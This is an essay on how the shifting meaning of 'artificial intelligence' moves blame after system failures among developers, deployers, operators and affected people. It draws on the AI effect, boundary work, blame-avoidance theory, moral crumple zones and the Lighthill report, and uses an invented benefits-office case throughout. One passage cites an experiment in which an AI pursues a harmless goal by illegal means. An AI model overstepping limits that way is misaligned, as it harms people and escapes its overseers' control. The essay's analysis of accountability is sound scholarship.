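# How shifting definitions of artificial intelligence redistribute blame after system failures

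## What the label "AI" covers and how blame works

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) is the name of a research field, and people also use it for the programs and machines the field produces. The name has never had settled limits. A company may sell a product as AI, call it a tool when a customer complains, and classify it as ordinary software after ten years of uneventful use, all without changing the code. Relabelling means changing the word for a system while the technique stays largely the same. It matters after a failure because the choice of word can influence where people look for whoever was at fault. Someone told that "the AI did it" may look in a different place than someone told that "the clerk pressed the wrong button".

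Several parties may be blamed when a system fails. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, often a different organisation such as a bank or housing office, puts it into use. Users, usually the deployer's employees, operate it, and the people its output affects may never see it. Changing the system's label can shift fault among these parties unfairly, but it can also correct a label that was wrong from the start, as when a spokesman admits after a failure that a product sold as AI never contained any.

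### Technique, comparison with people, function

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted to present a research programme and, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), to solicit funds for it. One of their aims, according to the proposal as quoted in Communications of the ACM, was to get machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

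That definition compares computers with people, as many still do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, refers to computer systems that perform tasks typically requiring human intelligence. The problem is the word "now", which ties the definition to the present. In a version reproduced in the blog post *shapeshifting definitions of ai* (2025), the textbook writers Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight make this explicit by saying that AI researchers look for ways to get computers to do whatever people still do better "at the moment". Taken literally, this means a task stops counting as AI once people no longer do it better.

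Other definitions are based on technique. *Look* (2025), a study of AI in the workplace, defines AI as the set of methods that allow a computer system to behave intelligently, but concedes that no single definition exists. Lists of these methods differ. A short list might include only machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to examples. A longer one would add expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes AI as a research programme from AI as a collection of methods, and observes that people use many of the methods outside the programme.

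A functional definition classifies a system by what it does. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) sorts these functions into prediction, pattern recognition and generation. It also tries to show that AI systems form real kinds, groupings that exist in the world and not only in our vocabulary, but reports that the attempt fails.

Suppose a benefits office runs two programs, a calculator and a risk model. The calculator works out how much housing benefit a household should get. It applies a few hundred if-then rules about income, rent and family size, which officials wrote from the regulations. The risk model scores each claim for likely fraud. A training procedure fitted its numbers to several years of past claims, so nobody wrote its rules.

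A definition by technique covers the risk model whether its list of techniques is short or long, but it covers the calculator only if the list includes rule-based reasoning. Both seem to qualify under a definition that compares machines with people, since caseworkers used to do both jobs. If that definition is limited to tasks people do better "at the moment", it excludes the calculator, because no caseworker matches it at arithmetic, and includes the risk model only while it is worse than an experienced investigator. Under a definition by function, the risk model clearly counts as prediction, but the calculator is harder to classify. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics* counts the computing of "numerical scores or labels for classifying data points" as prediction, and "eligible, £412 a month" looks much like a label and a number. A reader who thinks prediction requires some uncertainty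 would exclude the calculator. AI100's *Defining AI*, from Stanford University's long-running study of the field, places even a pocket calculator on its spectrum of intelligence, while granting that such devices bear little resemblance to today's AI.

An official can say the calculator "isn't AI" without lying, because that is true under some respectable definitions and false under others. A statutory definition settles the question only for that statute, and official definitions are themselves ambiguous. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of the definitions trace back to a few sources, chiefly one textbook and the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and that ambiguities were passed on with the wording. The paper also cites a 2019 comparison by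 Krafft and colleagues, in which AI researchers favoured definitions based on technical functionality and policymakers favoured comparisons with human thought and behaviour. An engineer and a minister may therefore disagree about whether a failed system was AI even when they agree on every fact about it.

### The AI effect

Systems tend to lose the label "AI" once they succeed. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, describes the thinking behind this "AI effect": people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it does not once a machine succeeds. In the usual example, good chess play counted as a measure of intelligence until engines beat the masters by searching mechanically through possible moves, and people then largely abandoned the test (*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, 2026). People have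 also largely abandoned the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, now that language models effectively pass it.

Much of the folklore about what counts as AI comes from three sayings, which are about different things. The best known is by Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at the research centre PARC, and it is usually misquoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". According to the list of adages in his *CV*, he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970. This is his own recollection, written down long afterwards, but his explanation fits this wording better than the popular one. He says that many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. The difference matters for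 blame because someone can deny that a chess engine is intelligent and still call it AI.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, usually gets credit for the remark that whenever somebody made a computer do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics answered "That's not thinking". Daring Fireball (2016) quotes the full sentence, and the usual citation is page 204 of the 2004 edition of her book *Machines Who Think*. Her view is better documented in a short essay for the website Edge, where she writes that the central issue is "the social, not scientific, definition" of thinking. The critics she describes, like those Tesler describes, are arguing about a mental quality.

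The remark attributed to Rodney Brooks that people call a thing mere computation once they understand it comes from an article by Jennifer Kahn in *Wired* in March 2002. A month later Brooks, then director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made a different point in an interview, MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002). Brooks said AI was everywhere and "People just don't notice it", with examples including fuel injection, airport gate scheduling and video game opponents. In these cases the AI sits inside a product with another name, and nobody has redefined it. When gate-scheduling software strands a plane, the passengers blame the airline.

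In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes at length, Alan Turing suggested why people stop calling a system intelligent once they understand it. He wrote that whether we see intelligence in an object depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object, so one person may see it where another, who has "found out the rules of its behaviour", does not. If he was right, the people who investigate a failure will probably be the least inclined to call the system intelligent, because their job is to find out those rules. They may start calling it "software" without meaning to protect anyone.

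Most of the support for the AI effect consists of anecdotes like these. The psychologists Monin and Santoro measured a related but distinct effect and gave it the same name. In one of their experiments, as Stanford Graduate School of Business describes it, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people see as distinctively human, such as personality and morality. This fits Tesler's explanation well, but it doesn't show whether the participants would have called a particular piece of software AI.

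Changing the test for intelligence after a machine passes it can also be defended, since the result sometimes shows that the test was wrong. When a machine wins at chess by brute search, people learn that one can play chess well without much general intelligence. Some sceptics also held this view of chess from the start. Gonçalves reports that Turing was content with chess as a first test until 1949, when critics including Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi pressed their objections. They dismissed chess as rule-bound, decades before any program beat a world champion. The defence works less well for language, which is the skill those critics asked for. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before machines mastered language, that using it requires no intelligence.

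The label can also disappear for reasons unrelated to success. From the late 1980s, during an "AI winter" when funding and interest were low, researchers gradually dropped the term in favour of narrower ones such as "neural networks" (Prospect, 2002).

### What "blame" can mean

In everyday speech, "blame" can mean at least four things. Causal contribution means that the harm would not have happened if a given part had been different. Moral blame also requires a person or organisation that could have foreseen the harm and acted otherwise. Legal liability depends on the duties that the law or a contract places on someone, and a firm can be liable without being morally at fault, or morally at fault without being liable. Public reputation is what customers, voters and colleagues come to think of a person or organisation.

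A label affects some kinds of blame much more than others. Suppose a hospital loses a day's appointments because a security certificate expired, after a manager skipped the test, and it tells the press that "the AI" failed. Patients may think worse of the supplier, but the hospital owes them the same as before, and the manager is as culpable as before. The label doesn't change the cause either, though it may change where people look for it. Moral blame is easier to shift because labels carry suggestions about control. "AI" suggests behaviour that nobody chose, while "tool" suggests that someone was using it.

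How a system is put together can matter in law even when the label "AI" does not. Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and architecture, and "system" the model plus everything around it, including an interface. They report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene materials. The court placed the fault with the system's developer, not the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the output. The facial recognition company Clearview AI tried a similar division in its own defence. When regulators said that its system violated privacy rights, Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. The company kept operating in most of the United States but lost the EU, Canadian and Australian markets. Sun and colleagues attribute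 these outcomes primarily to differences in privacy law, rather than to Clearview's argument.

### Four moves

Someone can apply the label or refuse it, after a success or after a failure. The incentives look roughly like this:

| Move | Typical wording | Who gains | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it AI after a success | "Our AI caught the fraud" | The vendor and AI researchers, through sales, funds and credit | Buyers who then trust it too far; staff who did part of the work |
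| Deny it is AI after a success | "It's just good software" | Engineers in other fields; a deployer that wants less scrutiny | AI researchers, who lose the credit; affected people, if safeguards depend on the word |
| Call it AI after a failure | "The AI made a mistake" | The deployer's managers, and officials who set the policy | The developer, and other firms that sell AI |
| Deny it is AI after a failure | "It's only a tool" | The developer, and the reputation of AI generally | The user who operated it; the deployer that set it up |

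An incentive is weak evidence of a motive and no evidence that a statement is false. When Brooks credited AI with fuel injection and gate scheduling, he was running what the interviewer called the largest AI laboratory in the world and stood to gain from the credit, but his claim may still be correct. When the claim in the top row is false or inflated, it is usually called AI washing.

A vendor invites more suspicion when it calls its product AI in the brochure and "only a tool" in the apology. Even then, the two statements may not conflict, since a program can be both. But by changing the emphasis, the vendor also changes the buyer's idea of who was supposed to be monitoring the program.

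### One failure, five descriptions

In the invented benefits office, a vendor supplied the risk model and advised suspending payment on any claim that scores above 0.9. A contractor who installed the system set the threshold at 0.8. The vendor trained the model on the office's old records, in which clerks had often marked late paperwork as fraud. The director decided that payments should stop as soon as a claim is flagged, before the full review. A caseworker can override a flag and has ninety seconds per case to do it.

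A cleaner with three part-time employers sends in a payslip late. The model scores the claim 0.83, the caseworker confirms the flag, and payments stop for eleven weeks, until a reviewer finds nothing wrong. By then the cleaner is behind on rent.

Calling this an AI error directs attention to the model, and through it to the vendor. The score was wrong, so the label is accurate as far as it goes. "User error" points to the caseworker, who had an override button and did not use it. It could also be stretched to cover the cleaner, who sent the payslip late. "Configuration error" points to the contractor. "Bad data" points to the clerks who kept the records, or perhaps to the vendor for training the model on them unchecked. In practice it may single out nobody, because there were many clerks and some have retired. "Bad policy" points to the director and to whoever approved the rule that payment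 stops before anyone asks questions.

All five descriptions are true. A correct score, an override, a threshold of 0.9, more accurate records or a policy of paying during review would each have kept the cleaner's payments going. The causal facts therefore give no reason to prefer one description over another.

The choice of description is not arbitrary, because the remedies help different numbers of people. Suppose the office suspends 1,000 claims in a year, 300 of them wrongly, and 240 of those 300 score between 0.8 and 0.9. Resetting the threshold spares the 240 but leaves the other 60 people without money. Paying during review spares all 300, but also means paying the other 700 claims for some weeks longer. Retraining the caseworker helps only with the cases that caseworker reviews, and not much even then, because each gets only ninety seconds. An office that settles on "user error" has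 chosen a true description with a poor remedy, and blames the person with the least power to change anything.

Some of this would change if the same suspension came from the calculator instead of the risk model, under a rule that stops payment when a payslip is more than ten days late. Somebody wrote that rule and somebody approved it, and their names are probably on file. "AI error" would then be a poor description even for a person who counts rule-based programs as AI, because the program did exactly what officials programmed it to do. The learned model has no such rule to point to. An official who says that nobody chose this particular outcome may be right about the score, but the official still chose what happens to people who get one.

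## Theories of how a change of name can move blame

Sociologists, political scientists and philosophers have proposed several mechanisms that can help explain which of the five descriptions of the cleaner's case ends up in the benefits office's press statement. Some concern why a speaker picks a word, and others concern how listeners respond to it. A spokesman can try to move blame with a label and fail, so evidence about what speakers attempt doesn't show who ends up being blamed.

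### Boundary work

Philosophers have not agreed on what separates science from non-science, yet funding bodies and journal editors make the distinction every day. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) examined how scientists make it in public. He used the term "boundary work" for attributing selected characteristics to one's own field in order to exclude someone else, and found that the characteristics chosen depend on who is being excluded. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at London's Royal Institution, described science as practical and empirical when his rival was the Church, but as theoretical and indifferent to profit when his rivals were engineers.

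Gieryn found three purposes for drawing a boundary around science. The first is expansion, as when Tyndall sought authority and money that clergymen and engineers already had. The second is expulsion, which Gieryn calls "monopolization", of rivals who claim the same name. Anatomists in Edinburgh, for example, pushed out the phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull. The third is to protect a profession's autonomy by blaming outsiders for the consequences of its work. Gieryn's example is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences on whether open publication was helping the Soviet military. Its panel separated university research from the technology that others made with it, and attributed the leaks mainly to espionage, equipment sales and illegal trade. But when it discussed funding, the panel stressed how much university research contributes to technology.

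The AI label can serve each of these purposes. Brooks was expanding the field when he credited AI with fuel injection. A researcher who says after a failure that the product "was never real AI" is expelling it, which keeps the failure off the field's record. Expulsion can also follow success. Some phrenological ideas entered mainstream physiological psychology while the phrenologists stayed outside, and engineers can likewise keep a technique but drop its old name. A developer protects its autonomy when it says that it only builds models and that the customer chose how to use them. Clearview made this kind of defence when it described its algorithm as a neutral component.

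If boundary work explains relabelling, the definition of "AI" should change with the audience while the technique stays the same. Someone could check this by comparing a firm's advertisements and grant applications with its statements to investigators. Different definitions would support the theory, while a single definition throughout would count against it. Using two definitions wouldn't make the firm dishonest. Gieryn refuses to accuse his scientists of "bad faith", because science really is both pure and applied.

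Boundary work also fails fairly often. Tyndall advised the British government on lighthouses for sixteen years, but officials eventually sided with the engineers. A few months after the 1982 report, the Reagan administration was reviewing how to control the publication of sensitive papers anyway.

### Blame avoidance

The political scientist Christopher Hood studied the same kind of behaviour among politicians and officials. A review of his book on the LSE blog lists three types of strategy: presentational, agency, and policy or operational. Presentational strategies rely on spin. Agency strategies concern formal responsibility for a task, which an official can delegate to someone else. Policy strategies include choosing procedures that leave little to judgement, so that everyone involved can say they followed the rules.

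The benefits office could use all three. Its press officer can announce an "AI error", its contract can make the vendor answerable for "the AI system", and its manual can require caseworkers to confirm every flag above the threshold. A change of label is a presentational move, but it works better if the delegation and the rules are already in place. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance. Describing the risk model as "decision support" in the manual from the first day would be anticipatory. The office would not need to change the wording after a failure, so a study that counted only changes of name would miss this strategy.

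If a change of name is reactive blame avoidance, it should come when criticism rises, not when an engineer reports a new finding. Researchers can measure such timing. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, by Hood, Jennings and colleagues, examined failures of the public exam systems in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. It tested whether officeholders respond to intense blame in stages, and estimated how each response affected the next day's level of blame. The results did not fit the hypothesis precisely but were broadly consistent with blame-avoidance theory. Two exam failures are a small sample, but the same method would work on a company's statements after an outage.

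According to Princeton University Press's summary of *The Blame Game*, Hood argues that blame avoidance can help to pin down responsibility. For example, a director who says that the vendor's model caused the suspensions has made a specific claim, and the vendor has good reason to respond by publishing the email in which it recommended a threshold of 0.9.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four features of computing that stop anyone from answering for harm. She and her co-authors revisited them for machine learning: Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, start from the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Each barrier interferes with a different part of that judgement:

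- **Many hands** hides who caused the harm. One group picks the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it, and all of them may build on a model that a large company released for general use.
- **Bugs** hide fault, because people treat software errors as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented.
- **The computer as scapegoat** hides the people who could answer. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing.
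- **Ownership without liability** separates blame from its consequences. Companies claim strong property rights in their software while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Relabelling moves blame mostly by calling a failure a bug or by making the machine a scapegoat, and a developer can alternate between the two. Suppose a model for detecting tumours is 94 per cent accurate, as its makers promised, so it gets 60 of 1,000 scans wrong. When one of those 60 patients complains, the developer can reply that the model is performing to specification. If the patient answers that a specification is no excuse for a missed tumour, the developer can call that one case a bug. Neither reply identifies who decided that 60 errors were acceptable. Cooper and colleagues describe this switching between replies and point out that the error rate results from human decisions, though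 people come to treat it as a fixed property of the machine.

They suggest that calling an error a "bug" may have been an obvious dodge in 1996. It's less obvious now, because some error really is built into statistical methods. Newer terms make it even harder to tell a dodge from a real explanation. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call the problem "strategic polysemy", in a paper whose abstract Language Log reprinted in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). Terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" have a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one, and a speaker can draw on both. A vendor that attributes a false answer to "hallucination" may intend only the technical meaning, while customers imagine a mind that went wrong with nobody in control of it.

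The scapegoat barrier gives the clearest prediction about labels. Once people have an explanation that involves the computer, they should look less hard for the humans behind the failure. An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) complained of this after an algorithm produced disputed grades for British school leavers. It argued that the algorithm had done what people specified, but everyone blamed "the AI" and the people responsible kept their positions. The editorial's author still saw that people were responsible, so the effect can't be universal. Finding that audiences blame managers just as much after hearing "computer error" as after hearing "staff error" would be evidence against the prediction.

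Cooper and colleagues also point out that most researchers traced discrimination by algorithms to biased data and set about building training methods to counter it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or as an unavoidable property of machine learning. Strict liability is another way around the barriers. It makes whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pay for it, even without proof of fault, so a developer it covers gains little by calling the error a bug.

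### Agency laundering

According to Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, a person or organisation launders its agency when it uses a technology or process to take some action and lets that technology or process forestall demands to account for the results. This wrong doesn't require anybody to blame a machine. They see a clear case in Facebook's response to complaints that advertisers could use its targeting system for racist ad purchases. They also argue that school districts can launder agency when they evaluate teachers by algorithm, and that courts using decision systems can avoid doing so by making clear who is responsible for those systems.

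A scapegoat is someone or something that people are angry with, but laundering can succeed without anyone being angry. If the cleaner gets a letter with the line "your risk score is 0.83", she or he may not realize that a director chose to stop payments before review, so the director never has to defend that choice. The word "AI" probably helps, because a "risk score from our AI system" sounds less like a decision than "a rule the director approved in March".

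The empirical part of the theory is that people demand fewer reasons from managers when the organisation presents a decision as the system's. On this view, appeals will dispute the accuracy of the score rather than the policy. If complaints reached the director at the same rate whatever the letter said, the letter would not have prevented any. The moral part is harder to test, because laundering presupposes that the launderer was responsible, so someone has to establish separately that the director had a choice. Using the risk model is not laundering by itself, since a director who announced "I decided that payments stop at the flag" would be openly taking responsibility, however bad the decision.

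### The machine or the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computer stopped preventing the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly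 lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not on this plane. The official French report described a combination of causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish argues that Flight 447's pilots were blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Flight 447's autopilot met that standard, and no certificate covered the interaction between pilot and machine, so under these rules only the pilots could have failed.

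In Nissenbaum's scapegoat account, the machine takes blame that belongs to the people involved, whereas in Elish's crumple zone the nearest human takes too much of it. Elish presents her idea as a complement to Nissenbaum's, with Nissenbaum's barriers explaining why gaps in accountability arise and the crumple zone describing who fills them. But a particular audience can't place most of the blame for a particular failure on both the machine and the nearest human.

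Elish also describes a case in which blame fell on the machine rather than its operators. In the mid-1980s a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and a *New York Times* headline attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake". She notes several differences from Flight 447 and from the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early headlines blamed human error. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The machine also failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the automation at the plant and on the aircraft mostly worked as designed.

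These differences suggest that blame will fall on the operator if the operator could see trouble and had some power to stop it, the system met its specification, and the press reported the failure before anyone had investigated. All three conditions would hold for the caseworker in the benefits office if a newspaper printed the cleaner's story within a week. If instead a display fault had put one claimant's score beside another's name, and an auditor found it a year later, the headline should read "computer error". If reporters blamed the system in the first case or the caseworker in the second, that would count against the explanation. The explanation is still only a hypothesis worth testing, because it rests on a handful of accidents that Elish chose and that differ in many ways at once.

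Calling a system "AI" or a "tool" might also be enough to change whom people blame. Experiments such as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) can test this. In that study, participants rated an AI as more of a cause and more to blame than a human when the human had set a harmless goal and the AI pursued it illegally.

Both accounts hold that the managers who bought the system and set its rules get less blame than they deserve. This shared prediction is more open to refutation than either account alone. If the public and the courts regularly blamed the deployer first, whatever the system was called, Nissenbaum and Elish would both have described exceptions rather than the usual pattern.

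### Is "AI" a thing at all?

A journalist who reports an "AI error" and a vendor who denies that its product is AI both assume that AI is a definite thing, either present at the failure or absent. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how people came to take this for granted, whatever controversies AI may cause. In a passage quoted on Stephen Downes's website, she says that the term "works to escape definition in order to maximize its suggestive power". Promoters benefit from the vagueness because journalists, officials and the public fill in the meaning themselves. By her argument, critics can also reinforce the assumption that AI is a single thing when they fiercely dispute what it will do.

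Suchman prefers to treat "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques, which extract statistical correlations from large datasets. Bender (2026) similarly describes the research field as a collection of tasks, such as image processing, planning and theorem proving, each with its own community and conferences. If they are right, an investigator looking into the cleaner's suspended payments would do better to ask who supplied the old records, who fitted the model to them and who set the threshold than to ask whether the system was AI.

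Law and incident reporting need categories. A statute has to specify which systems it covers, and a database of failures needs a rule for what to include. If three benefits offices buy the same faulty risk model, and one files its failures under "software", another under "fraud detection" and the third under "staff error", nobody is likely to notice that the failures share a cause.

This reply shows that some category is necessary, but not that it has to be AI. "Automated decision system", meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people, would cover both the risk model and the calculator without anyone deciding whether either is intelligent. The choice of category still has consequences, as the autopilot certificate shows. If the certificate covers only the software, only the pilot can be found at fault, while a certificate for the software, controls and crew together would let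 investigators record a bad handover. Suchman's warning still applies to how people use the category. They can use it to decide which failures to report without treating it as the explanation for those failures.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

All these theories can make an honest correction look like an attempt to shift blame. A company that blames its AI for a failure, then finds that an expired certificate was the cause, has to correct its account. Three questions help to tell the two apart, although each is difficult to apply in some hard cases.

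If a system was sold or approved as AI before it failed, a vendor that now calls it "only software" should explain what the buyer was paying for. Malik (2026), in *human error is ok machine madness is a no no*, discusses three incidents that were officially explained as human error. In two of them Anthropic, which develops AI models, exposed unreleased files and then published 512,000 lines of internal code in a public software registry. The third was an attack on the software package Axios through a maintainer's compromised account. Malik asks why people forgive human error so much more easily than machine error. If they do, companies have a motive to prefer human error as an explanation. But the test of how a system was sold should apply to the component that failed rather than to everything the company sells. Anthropic sells AI, which counts against its explanation only if that AI took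 part in the failure, and a person can publish the wrong files without AI.

One test of a newly named cause is whether it would have produced the harm without the AI component. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Elish recounts that within days the police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault and left open charges against the safety driver, who had glanced down before the impact. "Driver error" probably fails the test here, because the same glance would probably have been harmless without Uber's system. A driver who looks down in an ordinary car can also kill someone, but this car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have stopped it in time. Running Uber's software disabled those features, and the software misrecognised the pedestrian.

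The answer therefore depends on what one imagines in place of the AI. The fairest substitute is whatever the organisation would otherwise have used. Here that is an unmodified Volvo, and on that comparison "driver error" leaves out too much. Amazon attributed an outage involving its own AI coding tool to misconfigured access controls, which raises the same problem.

**Does the speaker apply the same standard to successes?** In 1986, when the Airbus A320 was new, a newspaper article quoting an aviation expert said its computers could keep the plane safe "at all times" and protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". After Flight 447, on a later Airbus with similar controls, the pilots got the blame. This apparent double standard can be defended, because the computers' protection against stalling operates in normal flight but drops out when sensors fail. Someone who credits the computers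 with safety in normal flight and holds pilots responsible after a handover is applying one rule to both good and bad outcomes. Elish herself accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

The defence works only if the people who advertised the protection also stated its limits, and the phrase "at all times" includes none. The rule would also have to credit pilots for the handovers they managed safely. An investigator could test that by finding earlier flights on which the pitot tubes froze and the crew recovered, and checking whom the airline and the manufacturer credited.

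## Expert systems and renamed research, 1973 to 2010

AI researchers have renamed their work several times, and some explained why in letters, official evaluations and memoirs that historians can now read. These documents are good evidence of motives but much weaker evidence about blame. The failures were mostly disappointing research programmes and office software that people stopped using, and few had an identifiable victim who demanded to know who was at fault.

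### Lighthill's three categories

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an independent opinion from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in the field. Lighthill spent about two months reading and consulting researchers. His survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with a reply by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and comments by three other scientists. It sorted AI research into three categories:

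- **A, "Advanced Automation"**, aims to replace people at specific jobs, such as reading typescript or assembling products.
- **B, the "Bridge" activity of "Building Robots"**, produces devices that mimic human abilities, such as stacking blocks or holding a conversation, without doing anything useful.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system**, builds models of the brain and mind to compare with experiments.

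Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had promised, but that the bridge research between them was failing. Since nothing else connected the two, he also doubted that AI was a single field and predicted its "fission" over the next 25 years.

Lighthill's definitions made it hard for the bridge to succeed. A robot in his sense served no useful purpose, so a robot that did useful work would count as automation, and one that explained something about the mind would count as brain research. This resembles the AI effect, except that Lighthill's definitions ruled out the credit in advance. Terry Winograd's program, which conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, was an awkward case. Lighthill admired it and conceded that it had succeeded as a robot, but he decided that its main contribution was to the study of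 human language and did not change his verdict on the bridge.

John McCarthy, who had helped to name the field in 1955, objected to the categories. In a draft review dated December 1973, he complained that Lighthill had defined AI so as to "exclude our research goals from consideration". He wrote that most AI researchers wanted to study how problems relate to the methods that solve them, regardless of who or what uses those methods. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy suspected that the definition served a tactical purpose, because a research council should fund AI at some level if it has scientific problems of its own, but can drop it when better means appear if it is only a means to other ends. His published *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* leaves out this suspicion but keeps the complaint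 about the definition.

Sutherland responded with his own relabelling, in which B stood for "Basic" research instead of "Bridge". He said openly that "the same work is denoted, but the connotation is different". The connotation matters to a funding body because people expect bridge research to contribute to the fields on either side, but expect basic research to pursue its own questions.

The archival evidence for McCarthy's suspicion is mixed. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite a strong one. But Agar found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he may not have needed much steering. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, had drawn a map very similar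 to Lighthill's three-part one in a 1964 report for the same council. It had automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

McCarthy's review also lists several faults in the field, including what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone programs a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He could therefore agree that much AI research was poor and still hold that Lighthill had judged it by the wrong purpose.

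Michie (1990), replying to Martin Lam's article *Lighthill 17 years on*, says that after the Lighthill report, funding in Britain collapsed, his group lost its robot project in February 1973, and many trained researchers went abroad. He points out that the council had already endorsed a review by its own computing committee that earmarked machine intelligence for more support. Michie was not a neutral witness, but Lam (1990), who had more sympathy for Lighthill, also thought the report's influence was out of proportion to its text, and greatest among the large majority who had not read it. Lam recalled from his time as a civil servant that committee members who don't know what to think will often adopt the first strong opinion they hear.

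Michie may have suffered most. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill said that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill objected partly to how one department worked and who ran it, and a dispute about categories can hide that kind of judgement.

Many histories treat this episode as the start of a "first AI winter". The historian Thomas Haigh argues that no such winter took place in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM. AI had prominent critics from the late 1960s, but he describes the 1970s as a decade of steady growth for its researchers. He counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 and finds that printed references to the field rose throughout the decade. The textbooks were written by people trained at MIT or Stanford, so his evidence is compatible with a collapse confined mainly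 to Britain. This difference matters for explaining changes of name, because British researchers had reason to distance themselves from a damaging official verdict in the 1970s, while most Americans had much less reason to avoid the word "AI" until the late 1980s.

### Britain's "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems"

In the early 1980s the British government began funding AI again under a different name. It feared that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan for new kinds of computer, would leave British industry behind, and it responded with the £350 million Alvey programme. Part of the programme funded research on reasoning, vision, speech and language under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" (IKBS), though people would ordinarily have called all of it AI.

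Michie says Alvey's officials launched it "in scrupulous avoidance" of the term "Artificial Intelligence" because Lighthill had discredited it. Luke Georghiou, who worked on the official evaluation of Alvey, likewise says IKBS was deliberately coined as a synonym for AI. He adds that its inventors also wanted to avoid the then-fashionable term "expert systems", which they considered too loose.

Michie and Georghiou disagree about who chose the name "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems" (IKBS). Michie blames the officials, along with academic advisers from outside AI, while Georghiou says that leading AI academics came up with it. The term was at least older than the programme, since Sparck Jones (1984), in *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems*, reports that a research council subcommittee proposed IKBS research in May 1982, four months before the Alvey Committee did.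 If the academics invented the name, it probably deceived few of the officials who dealt with them. It may have been more useful in giving those officials a term they could defend to colleagues who remembered Lighthill.

If Michie is right, the new name didn't cover quite the same research as the old one in practice, because projects had to look as though they belonged under it. Planning researchers could point to their field's links with operations research, and programming in formal logic needed no connection with AI. Machine learning was harder to fit in, and private companies and individuals continued some of it without government money. Michie had an interest in saying so, since he championed programs that learn rules from examples. His account still shows how a name chosen for its reputation can later determine which projects get money.

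Researchers had escaped an unpopular label by choosing a new name, but few customers understood it. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), in a report on expert systems for managers, wrote that no topic in computing confused management more than intelligent knowledge-based systems.

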